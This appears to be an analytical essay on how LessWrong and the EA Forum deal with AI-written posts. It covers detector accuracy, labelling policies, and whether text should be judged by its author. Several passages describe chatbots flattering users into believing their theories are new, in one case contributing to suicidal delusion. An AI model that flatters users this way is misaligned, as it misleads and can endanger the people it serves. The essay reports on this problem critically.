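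Even with a fairly good check, a fail would be much more informative than a pass. Suppose that one in 100 claimed breakthroughs is real, and that the prompt passes 90% of real ones and rejects 80% of false ones. Of 100 claims, about 20 false ones would pass, so a claim that passed would have only about a 4% chance of being real, and one that failed would have about a 0.1% chance. These figures are invented and probably generous to the models, but they show why nobody should treat a pass as an endorsement. eggsyntax's advice to link to the model's assessment in the third check could encourage people to do so.

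The first check would depend less on the model's opinion if authors asked whether anyone has published the idea before, as one commenter recommended, instead of whether it is new. A model may say an idea is new to please the author, but the author can read any earlier papers it finds. The same commenter thought authors should respond to each criticism on its merits instead of deciding in advance how much the verdict counts. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled already have plenty of feedback on the details but lack an overall judgement, and that they will find a reason to ignore that judgement unless they commit beforehand to how much it counts.

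### What happened to the authors

Nobody seems to have measured whether the essays, the checks or the rejection reasons change anyone's mind. The commenter who questioned JustisMills's choice of audience asked him to publish any data on how well the essay worked, and thought this would probably settle their disagreement. LessWrong could have collected some with little effort by sending the essay to every second rejected author and comparing what the two groups submitted next. At the June 2025 rate, each group would have had about 120 posts within a month. The available evidence consists of comments people chose to write, so it probably leaves out most of those who closed the page in anger or never opened it.

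The most serious of these comments thanked JustisMills for saving the commenter's life. The commenter had named a chatbot, believed it was conscious and come to think that their theory would win rights for machines. They said that these illusions had almost led them to suicide. A moderator noted that the site would not normally accept such a first comment but made exceptions for comments on this essay. One account can't show how often the essay helps, but it is a good reason to be kind in a text sent to strangers.

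Another reader promised to rewrite their idea about alignment in their own words. They had thought they could remove the flattery by passing one model's answer to another with instructions not to flatter, but now thought this had made them too confident. That method is similar to eggsyntax's first check, so an author could complete the check and still be too confident.

Some people read the advice carefully and decided that it did not apply to them. One checked JustisMills's warning signs line by line and found that most did not fit, or that they had already taken precautions. They thought they could meet eggsyntax's requirements too, since they had built a system for controlled experiments, but still worried that they would never find a test that conclusively caught them. Another commenter argued that a score of 100 from a model that normally gives 75 to 85 is a real signal, and had treated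 such scores as a sign that their own work was sound. A different reader suggested telling people that even one warning sign is enough, because someone who recognises only one or two may feel safe.

Rejected authors also complained about how LessWrong had judged them. In a comment on JustisMills's essay, one said a moderator had rejected their post as machine-written although they had not used a model, and asked which features of style to avoid. Readers cannot verify this from the comment, but the Intercom appeal is meant for this kind of mistake.

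*A Constructive Newcomer's Reflection on LessWrong's AI* makes a similar complaint about the rejection of a first post, which was on how the internal workings of language models might borrow from human emotion. Its author had learned that the post was rejected mainly because it resembled AI writing, and proposed that people disclose any use of AI and that moderators then judge the content. LessWrong rejected the complaint too, under the label for LLM-generated or heavily assisted work. The author never says whether a model helped with either text, and outsiders can't tell whether the moderators judged them correctly.

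A more resentful author, whose rejection may have had nothing to do with chatbots, had proposed a way to measure whether AI is aligned. By the author's account, they added detail when the moderators found the post too simple and removed detail when the moderators found it too complex. A moderator then said that no version was likely to be approved as a first post. The author raised the matter in an open thread and was banned. They wrote that they would want to know if they were deluded, but that someone would have to explain it in a way they could understand.

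The commenter who mentioned Darwin had found eggsyntax's essay while working on a theory with an LLM's help. They recognised their project in its list of signs and felt crushed and humiliated. They then half-convinced themselves that the essay did not apply because the model had only helped to organise their reasoning, and they carried on with a constant sense of dread. They wrote to experts but never heard back, and they were unwilling to post the idea publicly in case it was good. Eventually they decided to write a paper for peer review, because reviewers would at least have to read it.

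## Detecting machine-written text

In early 2025 the moderators still did much of the screening by eye. One of them wrote in a comment on LessWrong's first policy that they tried to spend only a few minutes on each new user, so judging by style helped. The same moderator said that machine text had become much harder to recognise in the past month or two, and expected that judging by style would stop working before long. Another wrote that the team would have to automate more of the vetting.

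After watching submissions for a few months, the team decided to lower the threshold for automatic rejection, but LessWrong's March 2026 announcement did not include the old or new value. The software skips text inside the labelled blocks that the new policy requires for LLM output, but it scores ordinary quotations. The team therefore advised a user who wanted to quote someone else's suspected machine text to put it in a block, because otherwise the whole post might be rejected.

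According to one moderator, the decision depends on whether the text scores highly on Pangram, the detector the team uses, and whether it seems LLM-written. Both tests can miss some of what a model contributed. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, said an LLM had helped substantially with four of his widely read posts. All four scored 0.0 on Pangram, and two moderators who commented on them saw no problem.

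### How a detector works

Pangram and its rival GPTZero are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine-written text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how Pangram's developers pair a human text with a closely matching one by a model, such as a second review of the same film. Because both texts cover the same subject, the network has to learn differences in the writing. The developers also look for human texts that the network misclassifies as machine-written and use them in further training.

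Other detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. *A letter to the Editor*, by a new LessWrong member, takes this to be the main method and argues that it risks flagging people who write careful, orderly prose. QuillBot and GPTZero gave three of the member's papers scores of 55% to 70%, although the member says no AI was involved. The argument applies less directly to trained networks like Pangram, but GPTZero is also a trained network, so training doesn't remove the risk.

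Pangram divides a text into segments, gives each a probability and then produces an overall score and label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). A high score means the text closely resembles the machine-written examples. A score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the author used a model, because that chance also depends on what share of the people submitting posts use one.

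### How often detectors flag human writing

Developers of AI-text detectors report almost perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists their claims, including 99.98% on AI-generated text for Pangram 3.0 and 99.39% for a version of GPTZero. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues at Pangram (2026) report a false positive rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4, or about one human text in 24,000.

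Researchers can check such figures with texts from before chatbots became common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. The company's rate implies about one, so the results are compatible. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes tests of Pangram 3.1 and GPTZero on essays submitted to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2022. Most of these essays were 250 to 500 words long, and they are probably closer to a LessWrong post than the average web page is.

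| Test | Detector and what counted as a flag | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues, web pages | Pangram 4, "AI" or "mixed" | 0.01% |
| Isley and colleagues, essays | Pangram 3.1, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% |
| Same essays | Pangram 3.1, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% |
| Same essays | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% |
| Same essays | GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% |

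When Isley and colleagues lowered the threshold by counting "mixed" as a flag, Pangram wrongly flagged between 14 and 28 essays in 1,000, up from at most one. Because each applicant submitted several essays, between 6% and 12% of applicants had at least one wrongly flagged. That share is only slightly lower than it would be if errors were independent across five essays per applicant, so the errors did not fall mainly on a few people with an unlucky style. Regular forum contributors run a similar risk. If 1% of posts are wrongly flagged, someone who writes 20 posts has an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

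An error rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Visokay and colleagues also used an open model from Pangram, with a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections. It flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from the same period that mixed English with another language. Its errors clustered on particular sites, perhaps because it was reacting to page templates. The commercial version did far better on such pages, but LessWrong's error rate still depends on its own posts and threshold.

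A critic of the March 2026 policy cited a much higher figure, 14.75%, from a 2025 study of GPTZero. The critic described it as the average probability of machine authorship that GPTZero gave to human essays of 350 to 800 words. This average doesn't determine the error rate, which also depends on how the scores are distributed. A site that rejected posts scoring above 50% would reject none of the essays if they all scored about 15%, but one in seven if that share scored 100% and the rest scored 0%.

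The critic added that the study had tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and that models had advanced since. That matters for how well GPTZero catches machine text today, but not for the 14.75% figure, which came from human-written essays. Isley and colleagues counted actual errors and found a rate of at most 1.6% for GPTZero, even on its loosest setting.

Isley and colleagues also found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. They contrast this with a 2023 study that found detectors biased against non-native writers. The result should reassure people who write their own English, but it doesn't help those who have a model translate or rewrite their text, because a detector is correct to flag that text.

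### How much machine text they miss

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero recognised every text from three recently released frontier models and made no mistakes on 200 human texts. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still make no mistakes on a sample of 200 about one time in seven. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter had predicted that the prose of the best models would become much harder to detect within the year, but this test suggests that the detectors have kept up.

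Pangram 4 did worse on RAID, a benchmark whose machine-written texts mostly come from models of around 2023. Pangram's open model caught 72% of them. According to Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 missed 4% of the texts that the open model caught and 36% of the texts that the open model missed, or about 13% overall. The company reports a miss rate of 0.34%. Few people submitting posts in 2026 use such old models, but the difference shows how much the miss rate depends on the test.

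Short texts are harder for every detector. Pangram does not score anything under 50 words, so moderators have to judge many comments without it.

Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to detect. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts of this kind, in which the model had typically written about three quarters of the words. Pangram's open model flagged 94% of them, while Binoculars, a detector based on predictability, flagged only 34%. Even a high detection rate doesn't show whether a model edited a text lightly or heavily, which LessWrong has to determine. The paper on peer reviews concludes that a rule allowing models only to polish text can't be enforced at present.

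Detectors also give conflicting results on real articles. *AI use in American newspapers*, written partly by Pangram staff, compares how Pangram and GPTZero labelled 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 as human, and of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as human, it labelled only 10 as AI or mixed. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, but since Pangram rarely flags old human texts, GPTZero probably missed most of the 108.

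### How well people do

In 2025, one LessWrong moderator was quite confident that they could tell machine-written text from human text. A user asked how the team could know that no machine-written post had got past them. Moderators sometimes learn of their mistakes when readers complain, but they never learn of posts that fooled the readers too. Another comment in the thread described a March 2023 experiment in which a user posted LLM text on the site and received some upvotes.

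In a blind test, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate 100 essays, half of them machine-written, from 1 to 6 on how likely each was to be AI-written. If one essay of each kind were picked at random, the officers' ratings would put the machine-written one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The test used GPTZero's classifications as the correct answers, so an officer who spotted a machine-written essay that GPTZero had missed would have been counted as wrong.

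LessWrong's moderators see a lot of machine-written text and may well be better at spotting it than admissions officers, but a similar blind test would be needed to show this. If they were no better, reading for style would add little to a Pangram score.

The officers' suspicions also lowered their quality ratings, by about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale for each step towards "very likely AI", even after the researchers allowed for an essay's measured quality. GPTZero's classification of the essay made no clear further difference. A moderator who wrongly suspects AI may therefore judge a human author's argument too harshly. Moderators could guard against this by judging the argument before looking at the detector's score.

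### One threshold for two groups

The share of rejections that are wrong depends on who submits posts as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. New users submit 900 posts a month, three quarters of them machine-written, which is roughly how the queue looked to Raemon in mid-2025. Established users submit 500, of which 5% (an invented figure) are machine-written.

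| | New users | Established users |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written posts | 675 | 25 |
| Human-written posts | 225 | 475 |
| Machine-written posts rejected | 641 | 24 |
| Human-written posts rejected | 2 | 5 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 0.3% | 17% |

A single threshold is fair in the sense that a human-written post has the same 1% chance of rejection whether its author is new or established. But a flag is much weaker evidence against an established author, because so few of them submit machine-written text. *A letter to the Editor* cites the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The detector easily meets that standard among new users, where it rejects about 285 machine-written posts for every human-written one, but falls short among established users, where it rejects only five.

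LessWrong could use a higher threshold for established users. If this cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detector still caught 85% of machine text, only about 2% of the rejections of their posts would be wrong, and two or three more machine-written posts would get through each month. Or it could keep one threshold and have a moderator read flagged posts by established users before rejecting them. The moderator would read about 29 posts a month, or one a day, compared with more than 640 if they checked new users' flagged posts.

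A second detector of a different kind could also help. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million old English-language pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. A human-written post is therefore much less likely to be flagged by both than by either one alone, though requiring both to flag a post would let more machine text through.

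How much this matters depends on the false positive rate at LessWrong's unpublished threshold. If it matches the 0.01% that Pangram 4 achieved on web pages, the software would wrongly reject an established user's post about once every two years. At 2.8%, Pangram's worst result in the essay test, it would wrongly reject about 13 a month, more than a third of all rejections in that group. The team lowered the threshold just as it extended automatic rejection to established users, so it took on more false positives in the group where they make up the largest share of rejections. Authors can appeal only after the site has rejected their post.

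### What a score leaves out

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, compares the company to the device in a Philip K. Dick novel that distinguishes androids from people, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). A moderator usually also needs to know whether a post's ideas are sound. Someone may use a model to write up a sound result from their own experiment, or write a worthless theory without any help. The moderators have found that machine-written submissions are much worse on average than human ones, which makes Pangram's score useful for sorting a long queue. But the average is weak evidence about any one post, and it could change as models improve.

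A score also can't show whether the author believes the text. Pangram gives a machine-written essay the same score whether the person submitting it has checked every claim and can defend it or has barely read it.

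## The March 2026 policy: labelled blocks for AI-written text

In March 2026, LessWrong replaced its 2025 rule, which depended largely on whether a post sounded like a chatbot, with a policy that depends on how the author produced the text. In principle, authors may now publish as much machine-written text as they like, as long as they put it in a marked section that names the model. In the announcement, RobertM reasons that readers take a post as a report of what its author thinks, so an unmarked sentence from a model can mislead them even if it is true.

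### What counts as LLM output

LessWrong's new policy defines "LLM output" as text that a model wrote, even if a person later edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. Code does not count, nor does a person's text that a model edited only lightly. Authors may use a model to find or develop facts, arguments and examples, as long as they write these up themselves. If they borrow the model's language, the text no longer counts as human writing.

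Under this definition, it matters who writes the first draft. Suppose a person writes a 1,000-word post and a model changes 100 words scattered through it, while another person starts with a model's 1,000-word draft and replaces 900 of the words. Both posts end up with 900 words from a person and 100 from a model, but the first probably needs no label and the second is LLM output. A possible reason is that the first draft usually determines what a post claims, and editing may not change those claims.

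In a footnote, RobertM explained "substantially" only by saying that the team will know it when they see it. Habryka was more specific in the discussion, saying that a model may make line edits and suggest changes to a fairly small number of individual sentences, but that the editing is heavy if the model rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. Habryka also had no objection to a model suggesting that a section be moved.

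The safest way to use a model is to ask for suggestions and type any changes yourself. A user who described this method was told that it avoids the main problem, and that people who don't use it for serious writing are arguably making a mistake. The new editor, released with the policy, makes this easier by letting authors share a draft with an AI agent, which can leave comments and suggested edits. The agent can also write directly in the draft if the author gives it fuller permission.

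Some readers thought the exemption for research was too generous. One cared more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about who had worded them, and wanted authors to flag any facts they hadn't checked independently. Another replied that relying on a model's unchecked facts was ordinary bad research, like relying on a poor search result. A third pointed to a post on solar storms that relied on LLM research and that the site had featured. A moderator first defended the decision to feature it, then learned that an expert had reportedly found most of its plasma physics wrong. The moderator tentatively accepted that the post had more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought most objections to using LLMs missed the point. Under the new policy, a post like this needs no label if a person wrote the words.

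### Where the text must go

LLM output goes in an LLM content block, whose header normally names the model. Authors can also put it in a collapsible section, which needs no block if it contains only LLM output. If the section also contains human writing, they must use blocks inside it to separate the two.

Authors could already use labelled collapsible sections under the 2025 policy. The main change is that they can now leave machine-written text uncollapsed in the body of a post without making it sound human. RobertM told approved users to use the blocks only if they were confident people would want to read the text, and to watch the votes and comments. If the blocks prove a nuisance, the team will probably tell people to stop.

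The announcement extends automatic rejection to approved users' posts but does not mention their comments, so unlabelled AI-written text in those comments may still go unnoticed unless someone recognises it.

One user worried about drafts written before the change, because it would take a long time to work out which sentences had come from a model. A moderator replied that the new rule forbade very little that the old one had allowed, so if a draft seemed to break the new rule, either it had also broken the old one or the user had misunderstood the new one. The user asked for an explanation, didn't get one they found useful, and left the discussion.

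The moderator's claim is too strong if one reads the new definition literally. The definition clearly covers Buck's story, which Claude drafted and Buck heavily revised, but kave had not been confident that the old rules should forbid it. On paper, the 2026 policy is therefore stricter than the old rules with people who rework a model's draft well, and more lenient with people who want to show readers a model's writing.

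### The version now in force

The team does not seem to have revised the rule since March 2026. In August, LessWrong's page for the 2025 policy still referred readers to the March announcement for the latest rules. The clarifications, including Habryka's explanation of heavy editing, are in comments below the announcement, so an author who reads only the policy will miss them.

The older page also still has its section on AI agents and its ban on AI text by first-time writers. The ban is hard to reconcile with the March announcement, in which RobertM says only that a new user's post is "pretty unlikely" to get approved if it consists mostly of LLM content blocks. A first-time writer would be wise to follow the ban, since it is the stricter rule.

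### Six cases

The table shows how the rule applies to six common ways of using a model, for an author who is already an approved user.

| Case | Does it need a block? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dictated draft that a model cleans up | No, if the cleaning up is light | Habryka's reply; the written rule does not mention dictation |
| A translation by a model | Open | Neither the rule nor the moderators' replies settle it |
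| A paragraph that a model rewrote | Yes | Habryka counts rewriting several sentences in a row as heavy editing |
| A borrowed phrase | Yes, if it is a whole phrase in the model's wording | A reply explaining "borrow language" |
| A single borrowed term | No | The same reply |
| A model's summary of a chat, edited by the author | Yes, with the label "LLM+Human" | A direct answer to a user's question |

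Translation came up in the discussion only when a commenter who wanted to ban LLM-assisted writing suggested an exception for translations. Read literally, the definition probably covers a translation, since a model chose all the English words. But the author wrote the original, and a faithful translation would still report what they think. An author with weak English, however, may not notice if the model has turned "might" into "will". Until the team decides, an author could use a block or ask the moderators before posting.

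The line between a phrase and a term is also less clear than the table suggests. One user asked about adopting "having reached equilibrium", a model's words for an experience the user had described, and explaining it in their own words. The user presumed this would be fine, but nobody in the thread answered directly. Another user called the clause unworkable, because anyone who talks to models regularly will pick up some of their terms. The reply was that terms and useful concepts are fine, and that the clause is about whole phrases, such as the headings that ChatGPT and Claude often use. By that standard, the first user can probably keep "having reached equilibrium", because it names an idea.

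### Neel Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda often dictates a rough draft and gives the recording to Gemini. He includes samples of his earlier writing and asks the model to preserve his voice, then edits the result. He asked whether he would now have to put a whole post in a block. He thought the definition also covered four of his popular posts, which he had edited anywhere from lightly to heavily.

Nanda said that if the policy had required him to label those posts as LLM-written, he would have broken the rule or published them on a personal blog. He objected that it puts the same label on text involving very different amounts of human work, and said he would read that label as a warning of slop. He would have preferred a tag for the whole post that let the author choose from several levels of AI involvement.

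The reply was that such a tag would defeat the purpose of the policy. If a post is half machine-written and includes the words "I was surprised by X", a reader still can't tell whether anyone was surprised. Nanda then suggested stating that he stood by the content as much as if he had written it himself, and said he would cut any false testimony the model added. A moderator said this was roughly the standard the moderators used, but that authors were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Regular users made the mistake less often than new ones, though still too often. The moderator offered to let authors message the team before publishing to ask permission to leave out the block.

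Another author in the thread soon gave an example of such a mistake. They were dictating a long series of posts and having Claude clean up the transcripts. Two-thirds of the way through, they said the result seemed no worse than their normal writing. They later reported that the transcripts were "basically useless" and that they were rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed their dictation, which had left out explanations that they didn't need but other readers would. They had misjudged a draft that they had read and edited, even though the problem wasn't that Claude had invented claims.

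The moderators were happy with Nanda's own posts. Habryka had not thought about transcription when considering the policy, and regarded it as a completely different use of a model. He added that none of the four posts had struck him as slop. Another moderator noted their low detector scores and saw no problem as long as Nanda would not have to disown a claim if asked why he was so confident in it. Nanda suggested changing the policy to say "written or dictated by a human". He got a friendly reply, but the announcement still has the original wording.

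The policy defines LLM output only by how a person and a model produced the text. In these answers, the moderators also considered the detector's score, how the posts read, and whether Nanda could defend them. A post may meet the definition of LLM output and still do well on all three. The moderators also offered an exemption on request, which is not in the policy.

In a later discussion, one commenter was bothered by the implication that the real rule was an AI detector, "including the one in [Habryka's] head". The commenter suspected that Nanda dictated ideas rather than a complete draft, and inferred that the moderators had a different rule for him. The commenter thought this made sense because Nanda had shown that his work was good, but it was not the rule the team had announced.

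The criticism is partly right. Habryka's answer about dictation concerned a method, so anyone who dictates can rely on it. But the moderators were also judging four well-known posts by an established researcher, and a newcomer who uses the same method has no such record. Many new users already include an assurance like Nanda's in posts that a participant in the thread called slop. Raemon openly made this distinction, saying they would trust LLM content mainly from people who had written several posts with at least 100 karma, or obviously could. An author's record is evidence of whether they check a model's work, so there is a case for treating trusted authors differently. If the team wants to do this, it should say so in the policy, so that other authors can see how to qualify.

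### A label that readers could miss

To demonstrate the new block, the announcement included one in which Claude Opus 4.6 described the editor's features. Claude called the block "visually distinct", but many readers couldn't see it. One thought that only Claude's opening sentences were inside. Another nearly pointed out that the announcement broke its own rule by leaving Claude's text unmarked, but found the block on a second reading.

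The block has a header with the model's name, a small closing mark and a sans-serif font. LessWrong's ordinary text is in a serif font. Habryka made the design subtle so that curious readers could find out where a passage came from without being constantly reminded. He thought a large, obtrusive box would discourage authors from labelling their text, and from using AI at all. He accepted that some readers would miss such a subtle label.

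Habryka also thought that anyone who wanted to know whether a passage was inside a block could find out within five seconds by looking for the nearest opening and closing marks, as people do with a long passage in brackets. Jimrandomh, who had worked on the editor, replied that Habryka found the marks obvious because he had designed them. One reader said the comparison with brackets failed because the block was taller than the browser window, so both marks could be off the screen. That reader also hadn't known at first that there was a closing mark.

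Gwern had tried a similar idea on his own website, using a sans-serif font for editorial insertions. He often failed to notice the difference himself, so he switched to a typewriter-style font. The block's font is even less useful to people who read LessWrong through other software. One person's feed reader ignored all of the block's formatting, and the alternative site GreaterWrong may show ordinary text in a sans-serif font too.

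Nearly all the feedback on visibility was negative, but Habryka's side pointed out that people rarely write in to say a design works. A few readers complained instead that the blocks stood out too much. One found the change of font glaring. Nanda withdrew the word "intrusive" after looking at the examples more closely, but the font still felt slightly wrong to him, and he thought he might learn to skip such passages.

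Raemon wanted the blocks to look more like quotations than like slightly different paragraphs. This would show that authors can quote machine-written text, but that it is separate from what they say themselves. It would also keep people who are skimming from mistaking it for the main text. Part of the aim was to slightly discourage heavy reliance on LLMs for writing, which Raemon thought was a mistake for more than three quarters of LessWrong's users.

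Raemon's design fits the purpose of the policy better. A reader who doesn't notice a block will take its contents for the author's own view, which the rule is supposed to prevent. Habryka's concern about discouraging authors is reasonable, but a faint label may not solve it. One reader was glad that the subtle design would encourage people to use the blocks, because "then I'll know who to ignore". If readers skip anything with a label, authors will learn to avoid labels, however attractive they are. The team could test visibility quite easily by showing people a post they haven't seen and asking them to mark where the machine-written text begins and ends.

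Even a clear label would not suit every kind of writing. Several users write by passing a draft back and forth with a model, and one pointed out that good writing produced this way almost never divides into human blocks and AI blocks. Another suggested separate labels for unedited output, transcription, heavy editing by a model, human editing of a model's draft, and mixed work. The team agreed that the blocks fit such writing crudely and was considering ways to show the prompt or the amount of human editing, but worried that more options would confuse people.

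### The Effective Altruism Forum's rule

The EA Forum chose to label whole posts. Tremlett and Francis (2026) announced the first version of its policy on 7 May, in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*. Authors had to state plainly at the top of a post if a model had drafted a significant part of it. The forum's text editor included a question for every author about whether a model had likely drafted more than 10% of the post. Authors did not have to disclose using a model for research, feedback or correcting grammar. A non-native speaker who let a model redraft the whole post could publish it with a note.

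Most objections were to the placement of the disclosure statement. A user named Austin wanted to keep the first line for something that would interest readers or tell them what the essay was about. Austin also noticed that the forum's prompt was scaring people into disclosing even copy-editing. Tremlett answered that disclosure is for the reader, who might otherwise get halfway through a post before finding out that AI was involved.

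Owen Cotton-Barratt, another user, thought a notice at the top implied that something was wrong with the post, even when the forum recommended that way of using AI. He thought authors might then choose a method that needed no notice and write a worse post. Tremlett confirmed that the policy was partly meant to slightly discourage using AI for the final draft, but expected this to make posts worse only rarely. Cotton-Barratt suggested a colour code or a very short scale that readers could expand.

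People also disagreed about what writers should disclose. Brad West argued that a rule about drafting exempts people who put a model's bad research into their own words, but covers people who work carefully with a model over many rounds. In the discussion under the *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, one user compared disclosure to the ingredients list on a packet of food. Someone replied that people can't see what is in food, but can read a post and judge it directly.

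On 3 July the forum dropped the required statement. Tremlett and Francis explained that some authors had disclosed too much, including people who had used AI only for research or not at all. Others had posted low-effort generated text and said they had substantially edited it and endorsed it. LessWrong's moderators had given much the same reason for refusing to rely on Nanda's proposed statement.

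Under the version now in force, the forum scans every post with Pangram, the detector that LessWrong also uses. It then gives the post no label or marks it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. They don't label comments or short "quick takes", but would appreciate a voluntary note about AI use. They also move low-quality posts off the front page, and have found that fully AI-written posts are overwhelmingly likely to be low-quality or off-topic.

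Tremlett and Francis thought their original rule was less onerous than LessWrong's, but softened the comparison after Habryka told them the two were closer than they had thought. The July version is easier still for authors, who no longer have to track which sentences a model wrote. Readers get less information, because a post marked "partly AI-written" could have a machine-written summary or a machine-written argument. On LessWrong, readers can see which passage came from a model if the author has marked it honestly and they notice the block.

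The forums also differ in what happens when the detector is wrong. On LessWrong, a false positive can keep a human-written post off the site until the author appeals. On the EA Forum, the post appears with the wrong label, and the author can dispute it. Authors there can also check the label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This lets honest authors catch a mistake, but anyone can also keep rewording a machine-written post until the label disappears.

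## Should a text be judged by its author or its content?

Labels for AI-written text make sense only if readers have a reason to care who wrote it. Some LessWrong users think posts on a site devoted to good reasoning should be judged only by whether they are true and useful. The moderators also care about truth and usefulness, but they argue that readers can rarely check everything in a post, so it matters whether the named author has thought it through.

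### The testimony argument

RobertM based much of the case for the March 2026 policy on an essay by the user Tsvi. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), Tsvi argues in four steps:

1. When people share words, they care about the thinking that produced the words, often more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, text from an LLM has no such thinking behind it.
3. The text therefore can't do what human writing does in a conversation.
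4. So people should not share it as if someone had written it, and readers are better off avoiding text shared in that way.

Tsvi supports the claim about what people care about by describing what an author takes on when they assert something. The author implies that they have good reason to believe it and will answer questions about it, and they risk some of their reputation. Readers remember who has been right about which subjects because they don't have time to check most of what they read.

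Readers also need to trace claims to their source. In Tsvi's example, David decides that Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both relied on Eve, David has one witness instead of two, and he can find this out only by asking them. Similarly, when ten people post a claim they all got from the same model, readers may think that ten people looked into the matter.

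Tsvi also asks why anyone would post a model's text at all. An author who hasn't investigated a surprising claim doesn't know enough to publish it, and one who has could write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. One commenter objected that someone can investigate a subject well and still be unable to write about it readably. Tsvi would rather have the author's own clumsy version, because a reader can often work out what a person was trying to say, even when the sentence is literally wrong.

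Several commenters disputed the claim that models have no thinking behind their words. One pointed out that a reasoning model given a hard scientific task writes code, corrects itself and looks things up, which resembles an investigation. Tsvi had meant the kind of investigation that ends in new concepts. The dispute was never resolved, and the case for a norm based on this claim would weaken as models improved.

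When announcing LessWrong's policy, RobertM argued that the norm doesn't depend on whether chatbots have minds, only on the fact that the named author didn't produce the text. Plagiarism is bad partly because it steals credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes. An author whose model wrote a confident sentence may have to admit, when a reader asks, that they aren't confident at all. A commenter under Tsvi's essay made the same point about human ghostwriters, who certainly have minds. Forums never needed a rule against ghostwriters because they cost far more than a chatbot.

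Without the claim about minds, the argument is harder to attack but supports less. It shows that people should not pass off a model's text as their own, and a clear label meets that objection. It doesn't justify rejecting labelled text, so LessWrong's ban on AI text from first-time writers needs a different defence.

### Vouching and effort

Raemon worries less than RobertM about false statements beginning with "I". In Raemon's view, anyone who posts a text implicitly vouches that each statement in it is interesting and adds something to a wider conversation, whether or not it is the author's opinion. For example, an author might ask a model for background on a topic, get five paragraphs, agree with them all and leave them in. The paragraphs contain no false testimony, but nobody decided that readers needed them. Another commenter called writing a "proof-of-work", meaning that the effort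 shows the author thought the text was worth producing.

JustisMills made a related argument in an essay of March 2026. Clear prose from a person is evidence of clear thought, because someone who tries to write about an idea they don't understand produces a mess until they sort out the idea. Clear prose from a model doesn't provide this evidence, because a model can write clearly about a vague idea. If asked for sources, it finds weak ones and cites them as if they were authoritative. If asked to find holes in a muddled argument, it makes up objections, and the author adds caveats to meet them. The finished post has citations and caveats, but nobody has thought its central idea through.

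AI-written prose makes clarity a less useful sign that an author has thought an idea through. Suppose half of a forum's authors have thought their ideas through, and 80% of them write clearly, compared with 20% of the others. A clear post then has an 80% chance of coming from someone who has done the thinking. If a model writes everyone's prose, almost every post is clear, and the chance falls to 50%, the same as for a post chosen at random.

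JustisMills also described being tempted himself. He was revising the abstract of an academic paper to satisfy its reviewers, and Claude wrote a version that looked good. He decided to write his own from scratch, and only then noticed that Claude's included unnecessary material and emphasised unimportant points. Afterwards he showed Claude his version and accepted one of its two corrections. In this case, writing a draft made him think about the paper more carefully than reading a competent one had.

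Stafiniak and Claude (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, replied that clear prose was always poor evidence of clear thought. Academic philosophy has plenty of elegant writing about muddled ideas, and some original ideas in nearly unreadable prose. They prefer to judge a theory by whether it explains what it should, engages with earlier work, makes predictions and is consistent, though they accept that this is slower. Their approach suits a reader who has already decided to study a post, but readers and moderators also need some way to choose which posts to study, and even weak evidence helps with that.

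They also think JustisMills underestimates the problem. By their account, the best models now develop a vague idea into a whole theory rather than just polishing it. The arguments, citations and implications fit together, and the theory drifts towards whatever the user would like to be true. This is a serious difficulty for their own proposal, because they want readers to check, among other things, whether a text is consistent and engages with the literature. A reader who checks only those two things could approve a theory because the model made it look sound.

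### Letting votes decide

In a long critique of the March 2026 policy, one writer proposed leaving the decision to voters. The writer argued that few people post a model's essay with almost no input of their own, and that those who do will usually be careless in other ways and get downvoted. The writer added that authors could clear up any misleading wording in the comments, as they did before chatbots.

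But people have to read a post before they can vote on it sensibly. If, to use invented figures, 30 machine-written posts arrived each day and ten readers spent five minutes on each before it dropped out of view, users would lose 25 hours a day. The moderators do the same sorting in minutes.

Voters may also be too generous to AI-written text. Raemon had seen clear slop reach about 20 karma. In another thread, a user offered a machine-written comment as a decent example, but after some criticism agreed that it was less meaningful than they had thought. These cases are weak evidence because they rely on the judgement of people who already dislike such writing. The second is stronger, since the user who changed their mind had started by defending the comment.

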